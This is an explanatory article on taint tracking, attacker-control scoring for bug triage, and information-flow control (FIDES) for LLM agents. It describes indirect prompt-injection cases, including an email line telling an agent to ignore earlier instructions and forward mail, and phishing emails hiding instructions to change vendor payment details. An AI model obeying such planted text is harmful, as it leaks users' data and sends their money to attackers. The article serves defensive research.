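# Taint tracking and attacker control in ranking prompt-injection risks for LLM agents

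## What are taint tracking, prompt injection and triage?

Taint tracking is a software security technique that follows untrusted data through a program. A monitoring tool marks the data on arrival, copies the mark onto anything the program computes from it, and checks for the mark just before operations that could do damage. Researchers developed the technique for ordinary software and now also apply it to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a mailbox, a browser or a payment system. The main threat to these agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. Triage means ranking known risks so that a security team deals with the most serious first.

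### How an agent works, and how an email can redirect it

A language model only produces text. An agent is a model run in a loop, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form. The developer writes a system message with general instructions, and the user adds a task. An application sends both to the model, along with a description of each available tool. The model replies with either a plain-language answer or a request to call a tool with particular arguments, for instance to read the three newest emails. If the model requests a tool, the application runs it, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model answers the user.

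The model only requests tool calls. The application runs them and can reject any request, so developers can place a security check between the request and the action. The weak point is the context, which is all the text the model receives when the application queries it. For each query, the application turns the entire conversation into a single string that combines the developer's instructions, the user's task and the body of a stranger's email.

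In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. In one of the emails, an attacker has written a line telling the reader to ignore earlier instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The mail-reading tool puts that line into the model's context. At the next query, the model may respond with a request to send an email to the attacker's address, and an application without checks will send it. The attacker needs only the user's email address, not a password or access to the model.

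In indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no direct access to an LLM system plants instructions in material that the system later retrieves, such as a web page, a code repository or an email. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and showed that such attacks were possible. Most earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. In the paper's tests, instructions on a web page affected Microsoft's Bing Chat even when the user could not see them. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, because the system does not clearly separate data from instructions.

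An attacker does not always need the model to call a tool. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer who asks a model to assess a job candidate's CV, in which the candidate has written an instruction to declare them the best fit. The employer's prompt is trusted, the CV is untrusted, and the harm is entirely in the assessment the model writes.

Attackers now use these methods outside the laboratory. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails that also carried hidden instructions for the AI assistant that summarises the recipient's inbox. Hiding methods included HTML comments, text made invisible by styling, encoded data and zero-width characters. One invoice email contained instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority action to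 its summary, changing a vendor's payment details, so that an employee would wire money to the attacker. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another security company, Zscaler, found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

### Taint labels, sources and sinks

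A taint label marks data that came from an untrusted source, or that a program computed from such data. The source is the point where untrusted data enters the program. The sink is an operation with security consequences, where the monitoring tool checks for the label.

A complete set of rules for this, a taint policy, has to settle how labels enter the program, how they spread and what happens at a sink. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley (2010), in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, illustrate it with a program of three lines:

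```
x := 2 * get_input()
y := 5 + x
goto y
```

If the input is 20, then x is 40 and y is 45. The input is labelled, so x is labelled too, and y inherits the label from x even though the 5 added to it is harmless. The third line makes the program jump to the instruction numbered y. An attacker who chooses that number may be able to take over the program, so the policy in the example stops execution when a jump target is labelled.

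A taint-tracking system may label a value that does not derive from any source, an error Schwartz and colleagues call overtainting. It may also miss a real path from source to sink, which is undertainting. In attack detection, overtainting causes false alarms and undertainting lets attacks through.

The same definitions apply to agents, with tools in place of program statements. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) defines a source as any tool whose return value may contain attacker-controlled content, such as a web search or a mail reader. A sink is any tool whose use may affect security, such as one that sends email or executes code.

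The property that these labels protect is integrity. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, credit Biba with the observation that integrity mirrors confidentiality: confidentiality requires that information not flow to the wrong destinations, and integrity that it not flow from the wrong sources. Information-flow control is the enforcement of rules about which labelled data may influence which operations, and it can serve either purpose. In the simplest integrity scheme there are two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and an operator, written ⊔ and called the join, that combines them:

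T ⊔ T = T,  T ⊔ U = U,  U ⊔ U = U.

In the basic version of taint tracking for agents, Costa and colleagues label the model's output with the join of the labels of everything in its context, so one untrusted input makes the output untrusted. They accept that this may be too cautious. If a model reads ten emails and uses only one, its output still carries the labels of all ten, because ordinary tracking cannot follow data through a language model with any precision.

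### Explicit and implicit flows

Data can influence a result without any of its content ending up there. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, drew the distinction that the field still uses. In an explicit flow, an operation passes the data along, whatever its value happens to be:

```
email = read_email()              # untrusted
text  = "New mail: " + email      # untrusted: contains the email
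show_user(text)
```

In an implicit flow, the data determines which operation takes place:

```
email = read_email()              # untrusted
pay   = false
if email contains "approved":
    pay = true                    # a constant, but the email determined it
```

Whoever writes the email determines which of two constants the variable `pay` holds, even though the programmer wrote both constants and nothing from the email is copied into `pay`. The same happens in Denning and Denning's example, where a program sets y to 1 and then resets it to 0 if x is 0. If x can only be 0 or 1, y always ends up equal to x, although no statement copies x to y.

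Tools that monitor a program while it runs have difficulty tracking implicit flows. Suppose a tool labels `pay` only when the program assigns to it inside the `if`. If the email doesn't contain the word "approved", the assignment never runs, so `pay` stays false and gets no label, even though the email determined that value too. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that a tool cannot find every such case without considering the branches that the program did not take. The safe alternative is to label everything after the `if`, but this leads to label creep, where labels accumulate as the program runs and eventually cover results that the untrusted data never affected.

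When an agent calls a different tool because an email says something is urgent, the branching happens in the language model's weights, so there is no `if` statement to inspect. Cai and colleagues therefore define implicit influence by comparison. The email influenced a call to the sink if replacing the email with neutral text, and changing nothing else, makes the call disappear or changes its arguments. They still count a paraphrase as an explicit flow, because the content remains recognisable.

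### Detecting, blocking and ranking

People use taint labels for different jobs, and it is easy to take success at one of them as evidence about another.

Detecting a flow means establishing whether data from a source influenced a sink. Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to do this. After an agent's run, it analyzes the log and reconstructs the path from, say, a poisoned web page to an outgoing message. The researchers treat whether the action was unsafe as a separate question, and leave the user to confirm whether a detected flow is harmful in context. This is sensible because most influence on an agent is innocent. For example, a user who asks an assistant to put meeting requests in the calendar wants emails to influence the calendar. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also note in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of methods for recording what agents do, that a false item in an agent's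 memory can cause an action without justifying it.

Blocking happens before the action. One rule that Costa and colleagues propose allows a consequential tool call only if the request and all its arguments are trusted; otherwise the application does not run the tool. Such a rule only has to give a yes or a no for each call. It can treat trivial and disastrous actions identically and still work, though it inconveniences users whose trivial actions are blocked.

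Ranking puts a list of known problems in order. The need for it is clearest in ordinary software, where automated tools find bugs faster than programmers can fix them. Lacombe and Bardin (2025), in *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization*, cite Syzbot, an automated system that tests the Linux kernel with large numbers of generated inputs. In December 2024 it listed 1,561 open bugs, the oldest more than seven years old. They write that current practice is often to give every bug in a class the same threat level. An organisation with many agents could similarly have a long list of places where outside text reaches a tool, all labelled "indirect prompt injection".

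A method that gives every item the same score does not rank them, even if it detects every flow correctly and would block every attack.

### An email agent with four tainted flows

A small example makes the problem concrete. An office assistant reads its user's incoming mail and can set reminders, send documents, write summaries and pay invoices. A single email from an outside sender influences four things that the agent does:

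| Flow | What the email determines | Where the effect lands | Possible outcomes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whether the agent sets a reminder | Calendar | Set or not set | Untrusted |
| B | Which contact receives a contract | Outgoing mail | 50 contacts | Untrusted |
| C | The wording of a summary | The user's screen | Plain text of 200 tokens | Untrusted |
| D | Whether the agent pays a 10,000-euro invoice | Payment system | Paid or not paid | Untrusted |

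A token is the unit in which language models process text, usually a word or part of a word. The email determines only what the table lists. In flow D, for instance, the amount and the payee are already on file, so the only open question is whether the money leaves the account. The summary in flow C goes only to the user.

All four outcomes carry the same label because the email was in the model's context when the model produced them, and T ⊔ U = U. A more detailed label would not separate them either. Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list everyone who could have contributed to a piece of data, with the join merging the lists, but here every list would be "user, sender". The distinction between explicit and implicit flows does separate the outcomes, but not usefully. The summary is an explicit flow, while the reminder and the payment are both implicit, so the reminder, the least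 alarming outcome, is grouped with a loss of 10,000 euros. The contract could be either, depending on whether the email names the recipient or only describes them.

One remedy is to rank by sink, with payments above outgoing documents and documents above reminders, and to use the label only to pick out which payments and documents to worry about. This may solve much of the problem, but it is less clear how it would rank two labelled payments against each other. The attacker might only be able to trigger payment of an invoice already on file in one, but be able to fill in any account number and sum in the other. The summary is also hard to rank. Costa and colleagues by default treat a response to the user as inconsequential and do not check it, which seems reasonable for text that only one person will see. Yet Barracuda's invoice email worked through that kind of text, and relied on the employee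 who read it to make the payment.

A taint label means that an attacker may have had some influence on an outcome, but it does not show which outcomes the attacker can bring about. Lacombe and Bardin call that set of possible values the domain of control. It is also called the feasible set. Can a security team rank findings like these four sensibly from the labels and sinks alone, or does it also need to know the feasible set for each?

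## Why does taint fail to rank bugs in ordinary software, and what ranks them better?

Lacombe and Bardin tested how well taint ranks bugs in ordinary software. They start with a short program that has two bugs ending in the same sink. Taint tracking labels both, and the attacker can obtain exactly 40 values in each. But one bug can only crash the program, while the other may let the attacker take it over.

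### Two overflows at the same line of code

A buffer overflow happens when a program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, so that the excess overwrites whatever lies next to it. The program in the example receives a message and a number that gives the message's length. The attacker supplies both, and the number need not be true. The program should remove a 40-byte header and copy the rest into a buffer of 256 bytes. Slightly simplified, the faulty part is:

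```
uint64 size                          # no value yet
if length <= 296:
    size = length - 40               # goes wrong below 40
copy(buffer, message + 40, size)     # buffer holds 256 bytes
```

If the stated length is below 40, the subtraction gives a negative number, which an unsigned 64-bit variable cannot hold. The value wraps round to the top of the range, so a length of 39 gives a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 and a length of 0 gives 2⁶⁴ − 40. In this case, which we call the huge overflow, the program tries to copy about 18 billion billion bytes and crashes, whichever of the 40 lengths the attacker chose.

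If the stated length is above 296, the program skips the subtraction and never sets `size`, which then holds whatever was already in that part of memory. Here, that is the first eight bytes of the message, which an earlier function left there after checking that they do not exceed 296 when read as a number. The attacker can therefore set the copy size by writing it into the message. Sizes from 257 to 296 run past the end of the buffer by 1 to 40 bytes, and the attacker supplies those bytes too. This small overflow is enough to replace a return address, the stored location from which the program continues when a function ends, and so to redirect the program.

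A developer who understood both bugs would fix the small overflow first. Taint labels can't produce that ranking, because `size` derives from the attacker's input in both. Ranking by sink, which looked promising for the email agent, can't either, because both bugs do their damage at the same `copy` instruction.

### What it means to control a variable

Security researchers often speak of an attacker "controlling" a value without saying how much control they mean. Lacombe and Bardin build their definitions on the feasible set. For a variable v at a given point in a program, write D(v) for all the values that its type allows, and F(v) for the feasible set:

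F(v) = { e in D(v) : some input brings the program to this point with v = e }

Two yes-or-no properties follow, with |F(v)| standing for the number of values in the set:

weak control:  |F(v)| ≥ 2

strong control:  F(v) = D(v)

A variable can pass from one condition to another within a few lines:

```
x = read_input()      # strong control: x can be any number
if x != 0:
    use(x)            # weak control: anything except 0
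else:
    use(x)            # no control: x is always 0
```

Most interesting cases fall between the two extremes. An attacker has weak control whether they can choose between only two values of a 64-bit variable or reach every value but one. Both overflows in the example also fall in this middle group, so the two properties cannot distinguish them.

### What a taint label proves

A taint label does not establish even weak control. In the following program, which adapts a case from Lacombe and Bardin, the label stays on `x` after the attacker has lost all choice over it:

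```
x = read_input()
if x >= 0:
    if x <= 0:
        use(x)        # labelled, but x is always 0
```

A tracker can remove the label when a single instruction fixes the value, such as a test for `x == 0`. Here two tests together fix the value, and in a real program the conditions that do so may be spread over many instructions. To detect this, the tracker would have to store the conditions and analyze them together, which is much more than copying labels.

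The absence of a label is more informative. Lacombe and Bardin give this as the only guarantee that taint offers about control:

no label on v  ⇒  no weak control over v

They state this claim without conditions, but whether it is true depends on how the tracker treats implicit flows. In the earlier email example, a tracker that follows only explicit flows puts no label on `pay`. The sender still has weak control over `pay`, because including or omitting the word "approved" makes it true or false.

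The guarantee still holds along a single execution path, which is the exact sequence of instructions that the program runs. `pay` is always true on the path where the email contains "approved" and always false on the other path. The sender can choose which path the program takes but cannot change `pay` along that path, so the missing label is correct for a single path. Lacombe and Bardin analyse single paths in their experiments.

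Taint can miss an attacker's influence even on a single path. Suppose a program keeps a table of fixed values and the attacker picks the row. The instructions are the same for every row, but the result varies. Under the basic rules that Lacombe and Bardin list, the result takes its label from the table's contents, which are clean, and not from the attacker's choice of row. One optional rule passes the label from a memory address to the data read there, and another passes it from a condition to the assignments that depend on it. With such rules, a missing label is stronger evidence that the attacker has no influence, but labels also spread further, a problem known as label creep. A team that wants to rely on missing labels therefore has to accept more labelled cases where the attacker's influence is uncertain, and these are the cases that triage has to sort.

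### Counting the values

Research on secrecy had the same problem with yes-or-no answers. A login program that compares a guess with the password reveals a little about the password, and a program that prints the password reveals all of it, but a test for whether any information leaks gives the same answer for both. In *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties*, Yasuoka and Terauchi (2012) calculate that, for a password with four equally likely values, the login program leaks about 0.81 bits and the printing program leaks 2 bits.

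James Newsome, Stephen McCamant and Dawn Song carried this kind of measurement over to attackers in *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence* (2009). Channel capacity is the largest amount of information that can pass from one point to another, in this case from an attacker's input to a variable in the program. As Lacombe and Bardin describe it, the 2009 paper defined influence over a variable as the logarithm of the number of values that the variable can take, but its authors did not go on to use the measure for ranking bugs. Lacombe and Bardin divide by the largest possible result, so that the score runs from 0 to 1:

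quantitative control = ln |F(v)| / ln |D(v)|

The score is above 0 exactly when the attacker has weak control, and it equals 1 exactly when control is strong. The score is logarithmic, so it rises by the same amount each time the feasible set doubles. If an attacker can reach 2³² of a variable's 2⁶⁴ values, the score is 0.5, although that is only about one value in four billion.

The calculation gives ln 40 / ln 2⁶⁴ ≈ 0.083 for both overflows, because the attacker can obtain 40 sizes in each. The count does not show where in the range those sizes lie.

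Dividing by the number of possible values also means that a variable with two possible values scores 1 if the attacker can obtain either. The calendar reminder and the 10,000-euro payment from the email example would both score 1.

### Weighing the values

The remedy that Lacombe and Bardin propose is to give each value a weight that expresses how dangerous it is, and to add up the weights of the values that the attacker can reach:

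weighted control = (sum of w(e) over all e in F(v)) / (sum of w(e) over all e in D(v))

Someone has to choose the weight function w. For buffer overflows, the chosen weight is 1/(x ln 2), where x is the number of bytes written past the end of the buffer, so short overflows count for much more than long ones. The reasoning is that a short overflow reaches nearby data such as return addresses, whose position relative to the buffer varies little, while a very long one will probably crash the program before the attacker gains anything.

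There are too many values to add up individually, so Lacombe and Bardin replace the sums with integrals. The integral of 1/(x ln 2) is the base-2 logarithm of x, which makes the arithmetic short. In the small overflow, x runs from 1 to 40:

log₂(41) / log₂(2⁶⁴) = 5.36 / 64 ≈ 0.0837

In the huge overflow, x runs from 2⁶⁴ − 296 to 2⁶⁴ − 257:

(log₂(2⁶⁴ − 256) − log₂(2⁶⁴ − 296)) / 64 ≈ 5 × 10⁻²⁰

(Adding the weights exactly would give the small overflow about 0.095, since the integral is a rough substitute for the first few terms. The order does not change.)

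The small overflow scores almost the same as it did under plain counting, while the huge overflow drops to practically zero. This result needs both the feasible set, which shows that the sizes in the huge overflow all lie near the top of the range, and the weights, which encode the judgement that such sizes are of little use to an attacker.

The judgement can differ between organisations. Lacombe and Bardin observe that a bug that hangs a program may matter more on a server than in an offline application. The operator of a service that must never stop could reasonably weight crashes more heavily than Lacombe and Bardin do, and would then get a different score for the huge overflow from the same feasible set.

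### How Shrink and Split finds the feasible set

A reader can work out the feasible sets in the example by hand. For a real program, Lacombe and Bardin start with an input already known to trigger the bug, run the program on it and record the instructions. They then apply symbolic execution, which treats the input as unknown and collects the conditions that any input must meet to follow the same path. For the small overflow, the stated length must exceed 296, the value of the message's first eight bytes, read as a number, must not exceed 296, and `size` must equal that value.

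The analyst can then use an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to test the path for weak and strong control. For weak control, the analyst duplicates the conditions and has the solver search for two inputs that give v different values. For strong control, the solver searches for a value of v that no input can produce. Control is strong if no such value exists.

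Asking about every value separately would be hopeless for a 64-bit variable. Shrink and Split, Lacombe and Bardin's algorithm, describes the feasible set as a collection of intervals instead. It begins with the full range of the variable and does the following:

1. Find the smallest and largest feasible values in the interval, and discard everything outside them.
2. Ask the solver for an unreachable value between those bounds. If there is none, keep the interval.
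3. Otherwise cut the interval at the unreachable value and repeat the procedure on both pieces.

Suppose v can hold the numbers 0 to 15, and the conditions on the path allow only 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10. The algorithm might proceed like this:

| Interval | After shrinking | Unreachable value found | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 3–10 | 7 | Split into 3–6 and 8–10 |
| 3–6 | 3–5 | None | Keep 3–5 |
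| 8–10 | 9–10 | None | Keep 9–10 |

The final result would have been the same if the solver had found 6 or 8 instead of 7. Shrinking removes the other unreachable values next to the cut, so one split is enough for the whole gap. The number of steps depends on the number of gaps and hardly at all on the width of the intervals. Three rows would still be enough if 3–5 and 9–10 were each a billion values wide.

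A set with many gaps is much harder. If v can only be even, every odd number is a gap, and the algorithm would keep splitting almost forever. Lacombe and Bardin stop it after 100 splits. They also tested a variant that first looks for bits that are the same in all feasible values. Even numbers all end in 0 in binary, so the variant ignores numbers ending in 1 when it searches for gaps and treats the even numbers from 0 to 14 as a single interval.

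If the algorithm reaches its limit or the solver cannot answer in time, the interval stays in the result, but only its end points are guaranteed to be feasible. The analyst gets an upper estimate of the feasible set by including such intervals and a lower estimate by leaving them out, and the two can differ widely. When Lacombe and Bardin counted the feasible values in these intervals, they found that every value was feasible in some, while in one case fewer than one in ten million was. None of the corrections they could compute moved a bug into a different danger category, though in two cases the count did not finish.

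The 2009 algorithm also produces intervals. It cuts them at randomly chosen feasible values and uses sampling to estimate what fraction of each piece is feasible, which needs only simpler solver queries. Shrink and Split cuts at a value the solver has shown to be unreachable, so every cut removes at least that value from the set.

### Tests on 251 cases

Lacombe and Bardin compared the methods on 251 cases, each concerning the attacker's control over one value in a program. The cases came from one collection of 14 real vulnerabilities and 25 small test programs, eight of them taken from the 2009 paper, and another of 26 bugs from Magma, a set of real programs that researchers use to evaluate automated bug finders. The table combines the raw results they released with their software and uses exact model counts as the reference where available.

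| Method | What it determines | Correct or exact results | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taint tracking | Whether there is a label | 227 of 251 | Under 0.1 s |
| Weak control test | Whether two values are feasible | 251 of 251 | 3 s |
| Algorithm from 2009 | An estimate of the feasible set | 105 of 251 | 2 h 8 min 48 s |
| Shrink and Split | The feasible set | 237 of 251 | 11 min 52 s |

Taint tracking labelled 186 values, but the attacker could not change 24 of them, so about 13% of the labels were false positives. It missed no value that the attacker controlled, as expected from the guarantee for single paths.

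The main problem for ranking is that taint gives the same label to all 162 correctly labelled cases, although the attacker had strong control in 81 of them and less control in the other 81. Wrong labels are a smaller problem and would hardly justify a more elaborate method. The false-positive rate is 13%, and the weak control test removes all 24 errors in three seconds once the path conditions are available.

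Shrink and Split clearly outperforms the 2009 algorithm, but the size of the advantage depends on how it is calculated. Lacombe and Bardin report an average speed-up of 73 times, excluding the most extreme cases, while total running time fell by a factor of about 11. They had to write their own version of the older algorithm from its published description. Shrink and Split produced a tighter feasible set in 135 cases and a looser one in 11. The looser results were partly due to sets with many gaps, and the variant that looks for fixed bits reduced their number to 6.

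### Agreement with human ratings

A precise feasible set is only useful for triage if the resulting scores rank dangerous bugs above less dangerous ones. To test whether they do, Lacombe and Bardin analysed 15 vulnerabilities by hand and rated the attacker's capabilities in each as low, medium or high. They sorted each method's scores into the same three categories. One method was the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams widely use to rate severity from 0 to 10. Twelve of the 15 vulnerabilities had a CVSS score.

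| Score | Matches among all 15 | Matches among the 12 with CVSS scores |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted control | 15 | 12 |
| Quantitative control | 7 | 6 |
| CVSS | – | 6 |

For the memory overflows, the score is the weighted control multiplied by the number of bits in the variable. If an attacker can influence both the size and the position of a write, the two scores are added. The small overflow from the example scores 0.0837 × 64 = 5.36, which counts as medium, and the huge overflow scores 0.

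U-Boot, a program that starts the operating system on many small devices, had a real pair of bugs similar to those in that example. CVE-2019-14192 allows a wide range of write sizes, while CVE-2022-30552 allows only very large ones and lets an attacker do little except crash the device. Quantitative control barely separates them, with scores of 15.97 and 15.6. Weighted control gives 15.97 and 0.51. CVSS also ranks the pair correctly, at 9.8 and 5.5, so a human assessor could tell them apart without the feasible set.

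Counting the values an attacker can reach misranks bugs even more badly when they corrupt a code pointer, which holds the address of the instructions the program will run next. An attacker who overwrites the pointer needs to insert a usable address, and on 64-bit Linux the addresses available to ordinary programs have zeros in their two highest bytes. In CVE-2021-26567, a bug in the faad2 audio decoder, the attacker can give the pointer about 97% of all possible values, but none of them is a usable address because the overwriting data comes from a text string, which cannot contain zero bytes. In CVE-2023-43338, a bug in the mjs JavaScript engine, the attacker can reach only one value in 65,536, but these are exactly the values from 0 to 2⁴⁸ − 1, which have zeros in the two highest bytes. Counting therefore ranks faad2 above mjs, while giving unusable addresses a weight of zero results in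 scores of 0 for faad2 and 1 for mjs.

Lacombe and Bardin's published quantitative control score for the mjs bug doesn't match their own formula. They give roughly 0.000015, which is the plain fraction 2⁴⁸/2⁶⁴, but their logarithmic formula gives 48/64 = 0.75. A score of 0.75 would count as high, match the human rating and raise quantitative control from 7 matches to 8. The measure would still rank the useless faad2 pointer above the mjs bug, since the same formula gives that pointer more than 0.99.

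The perfect score of 15 out of 15 mostly shows that a weight function can express an expert's view of danger and apply it consistently. It is weaker evidence that another expert would agree with the ranking. Lacombe and Bardin made the human ratings themselves and also chose the weight functions and the category boundaries. Two of the 15 items are the overflows they wrote to illustrate the problem. They explain that the collection is small because few published vulnerabilities are both open source and reproducible, and each one needs manual analysis.

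Replacing the 1/x weight for memory bugs with 1/x² or 1/√x left CVE-2019-14192 and its twin, CVE-2019-14202, at the top of the overflow writes, and CVE-2022-30552 stayed near the bottom. The middle of the list was less stable. Changing the weight from 1/x to 1/x² reversed the order of the small overflow, which went from 5.36 to 15.23, and a bug in the libsndfile audio library, which went from 14.14 to 5.33. A team could therefore trust this kind of score more for finding the extremes than for ordering bugs that rank close together.

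CVE-2022-30790 is better evidence than the tally, because anyone can check it against the source code. This is another U-Boot bug, in a function that reassembles network packets from fragments. The function keeps a list of the gaps left to fill, and the analysts who reported the bug believed that an attacker could corrupt the list and then write data anywhere in memory. The bug received a CVSS score of 7.8. Shrink and Split produced the same feasible sets for it as for CVE-2022-30552, the bug that only allows enormous writes. Lacombe and Bardin read the code to find out why, and found that the function uses the list only to check whether a write is allowed. The position and length of the write come from the packet, and a separate check stops nearly every combination that would leave the buffer. Some limited writes outside the buffer are still possible while the function updates the list,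 and Lacombe and Bardin scored those separately at 2.37, a medium rating.

### Twenty-six bugs with almost no human help

In the ratings experiment, people had studied every bug beforehand. A team with a long backlog cannot do that, so Lacombe and Bardin also scored the 26 Magma bugs automatically, using only an input that triggers each bug and the report from a standard memory-error detector. For a bug that writes to memory, the score averages the attacker's control over where the program writes, how much and what.

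The scores group some related bugs together. One bug in OpenSSL, the encryption library, and six further failures that Magma's own checks had not caught all scored between 0.567 and 0.569. All seven shared a fix, which suggests that they were one bug reached in seven ways. Recognising such duplicates could save a triage team a lot of work. Four bugs that read from invalid memory scored exactly 0, because they can only crash the program. Three had entries in the public vulnerability catalogue, and the fourth had none, although it gives an attacker the same capabilities.

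There was no established correct ranking, so Lacombe and Bardin used CVSS for comparison again. They count 9 close matches among the 11 writing bugs that have a CVSS score, which is generous. The top of the list agrees well, but lower down, several bugs with CVSS scores of 7.5 or more rank below bugs with 6.5. The rank correlation over all 11 is about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same order. It is also unclear what agreement would prove, because CVSS had matched only half of the human ratings in the previous experiment.

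Lacombe and Bardin single out two bugs whose CVSS and control scores disagree. One is in OpenSSL and the other is in the image library libtiff. Both have a CVSS score of 9.8 but a control score below 0.03. Each bug writes single bytes outside the buffer, and the attacker determines neither their position nor their content. Lacombe and Bardin argue that such bugs are hard to exploit, but they scored only the first of several similar writes in each run and acknowledge that the combined effect could be larger.

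### Where a control score can mislead

Analysing a single path can underestimate an attacker's control, because another input may reach the same bug by a different path and produce values that the recorded path excludes. For one Magma bug in the libxml library, the size of the write may depend on the length of some text in the input file. The analysis cannot track that relationship, and Lacombe and Bardin warn that the bug's score of 0.017 may be too low. For triage, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate because it moves a dangerous bug down the list, where nobody looks at it.

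Two further tests show how sensitive the scores are to such errors. When Lacombe and Bardin fixed part of the input at arbitrary values to simplify the calculation, the sets of feasible sizes for CVE-2019-14192 and CVE-2019-14202 shrank by a factor of more than 50,000, and both bugs fell into a lower danger category. When they dropped some of the conditions instead, one feasible set became about 94 trillion times too large, but no bug changed category. This was partly luck, because the sets that grew most belonged to bugs already rated high.

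Several paths can in principle be combined, since the feasible set for a bug is the union of the sets for all the paths that lead to it, but the number of paths can grow exponentially. Testing gives an approximation with less computation. *NIFuzz* (Blackwell, Becker and Clark, 2025) measures leaks of secret data in programs of up to 278,000 lines by running each program on many generated inputs and counting the distinct outputs. The base-2 logarithm of that count is a lower bound on the channel capacity, because further runs can reveal more outputs but cannot remove any. Unlike a solver, this method cannot show that a value is unreachable. A solver can do so only if it can handle the conditions, which encryption often makes too hard, and a language model is an even harder case.

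Some dangers do not appear in a feasible set. A bug that causes an endless loop has no obvious variable whose values could be weighed. An attacker may also have excellent control over a value but rarely manage to trigger the bug, and Lacombe and Bardin treat reliability as a separate factor that a full assessment would have to include. The weights are also limited, because they encode what an expert already believes about an attack. If very large overflows have a use the expert hasn't thought of, the score will not account for it.

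*Exploitability by attackers and vulnerability prioritization*, an account of the work from CEA-List, where Lacombe and Bardin are based, calls the research a first step. It says researchers still need to work out how to assess the other aspects of exploitability, merge different analyses into one meaningful score, and run them fast enough at scale. Lacombe and Bardin have released their software and both collections of bugs, and their instructions allow about ten hours of computing for the main experiments. No other group appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique yet. Rerunning the software could confirm the feasible sets and running times, but to test the ranking, independent experts would have to rate a new set of bugs without seeing the scores.

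## What do taint labels achieve when they are used to block an agent's actions?

A taint label may be enough to stop an attack even if it cannot rank two bugs, because a blocking rule only has to allow or refuse each tool call. Several research groups have built agents around such rules since 2025. The most detailed account is of FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft.

### One request through FIDES

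Take the earlier attack on an agent that summarises emails for a manager, and suppose that the agent reads the three newest. With the basic version of taint tracking, the following happens:

1. The user's request enters the context with the label T (trusted). FIDES assumes that the user, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are honest.
2. The model requests the mail-reading tool. The policy does not restrict reading, so the application runs the tool.
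3. The tool returns the emails with the label U (untrusted). The application adds them to the context, whose label becomes T ⊔ U = U.
4. The model requests a tool that sends messages. The request takes the label U from the context, but the policy for sending requires T, so the application refuses.

The application refuses whether the model is following the attacker or the user. The attack fails, but the manager never gets the summary.

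FIDES solves this by keeping the emails out of the context. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context has, FIDES stores the data in a variable. The planner, which is the model that chooses the next action, sees only the variable's name. It can pass the variable to other tools without reading it. One of those tools is a quarantined model, a second language model that reads untrusted content but cannot call tools. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this division of labour in 2023. The request now takes three calls:

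```
read_emails(number=3)                        # stored as #emails, untrusted
query_llm("Summarise these", #emails)        # stored as #summary, untrusted
send_message(to=manager, message=#summary)   # request and recipient trusted
```

The application replaces `#summary` with the actual text only when it runs the last call. The planner has not read the emails, so its request to send a message is still trusted. The recipient is also trusted because the user supplied the name. A policy can require the request and recipient to be trusted but allow an untrusted message body, in which case the manager gets the summary. The attacker's instruction still reaches the quarantined model and may spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but it cannot change the recipient or start another tool call.

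FIDES also tracks confidentiality, with labels that list who may read each piece of data. If Anna and Boris may read one document, and Boris and Carla another, only Boris may read a text that draws on both. A second policy lets the agent send data only to people on that data's list. Costa and colleagues note that this policy would not prevent an injection by itself, but it limits what the injection can achieve, because the data can only go to people already allowed to read it.

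Variables do not help when the next step depends on what the emails contain. If the user asks the assistant to look for a meeting request and put it in the calendar, the planner has to find out whether there is one. It can open the variable, but this makes the context untrusted, and the policy then blocks the calendar entry. (FIDES can also give the planner a restricted answer, such as yes or no, which limits the attacker by design.)

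### What the labels can guarantee

Costa and colleagues worked out which properties an application can enforce by tracking labels as the agent runs, and describe them as a combination of safety and explicit secrecy. A safety property rules out an event that a monitor can recognise before it happens, such as a second payment during the same task. Explicit secrecy means that no explicit flow lets confidential data affect what an outsider sees.

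The formal definition looks at one sequence of actions at a time. Let g be the combined effect of that sequence on the stored data, and let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the data that differ only in their confidential parts. Writing =ₗ for "looks the same to an outsider", explicit secrecy requires:

if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

The same g appears on both sides, so the definition does not cover the possibility that different data might have led the agent to act differently. Suppose an agent reads a confidential salary and sends Anna the word "hello" if the salary is above 100,000 euros. The message is the same for every salary that triggers it, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy. Anna can still tell whether the salary is above 100,000 euros by whether the message arrives. The guarantee does not cover this kind of leak, called an implicit flow, much as the guarantee for ordinary taint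 tracking holds only along a single execution path.

A stronger property, non-interference, would cover this case by requiring that what outsiders see does not depend on the confidential data. Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive. In practice, it would forbid almost any publicly visible action once a tool might have read something confidential.

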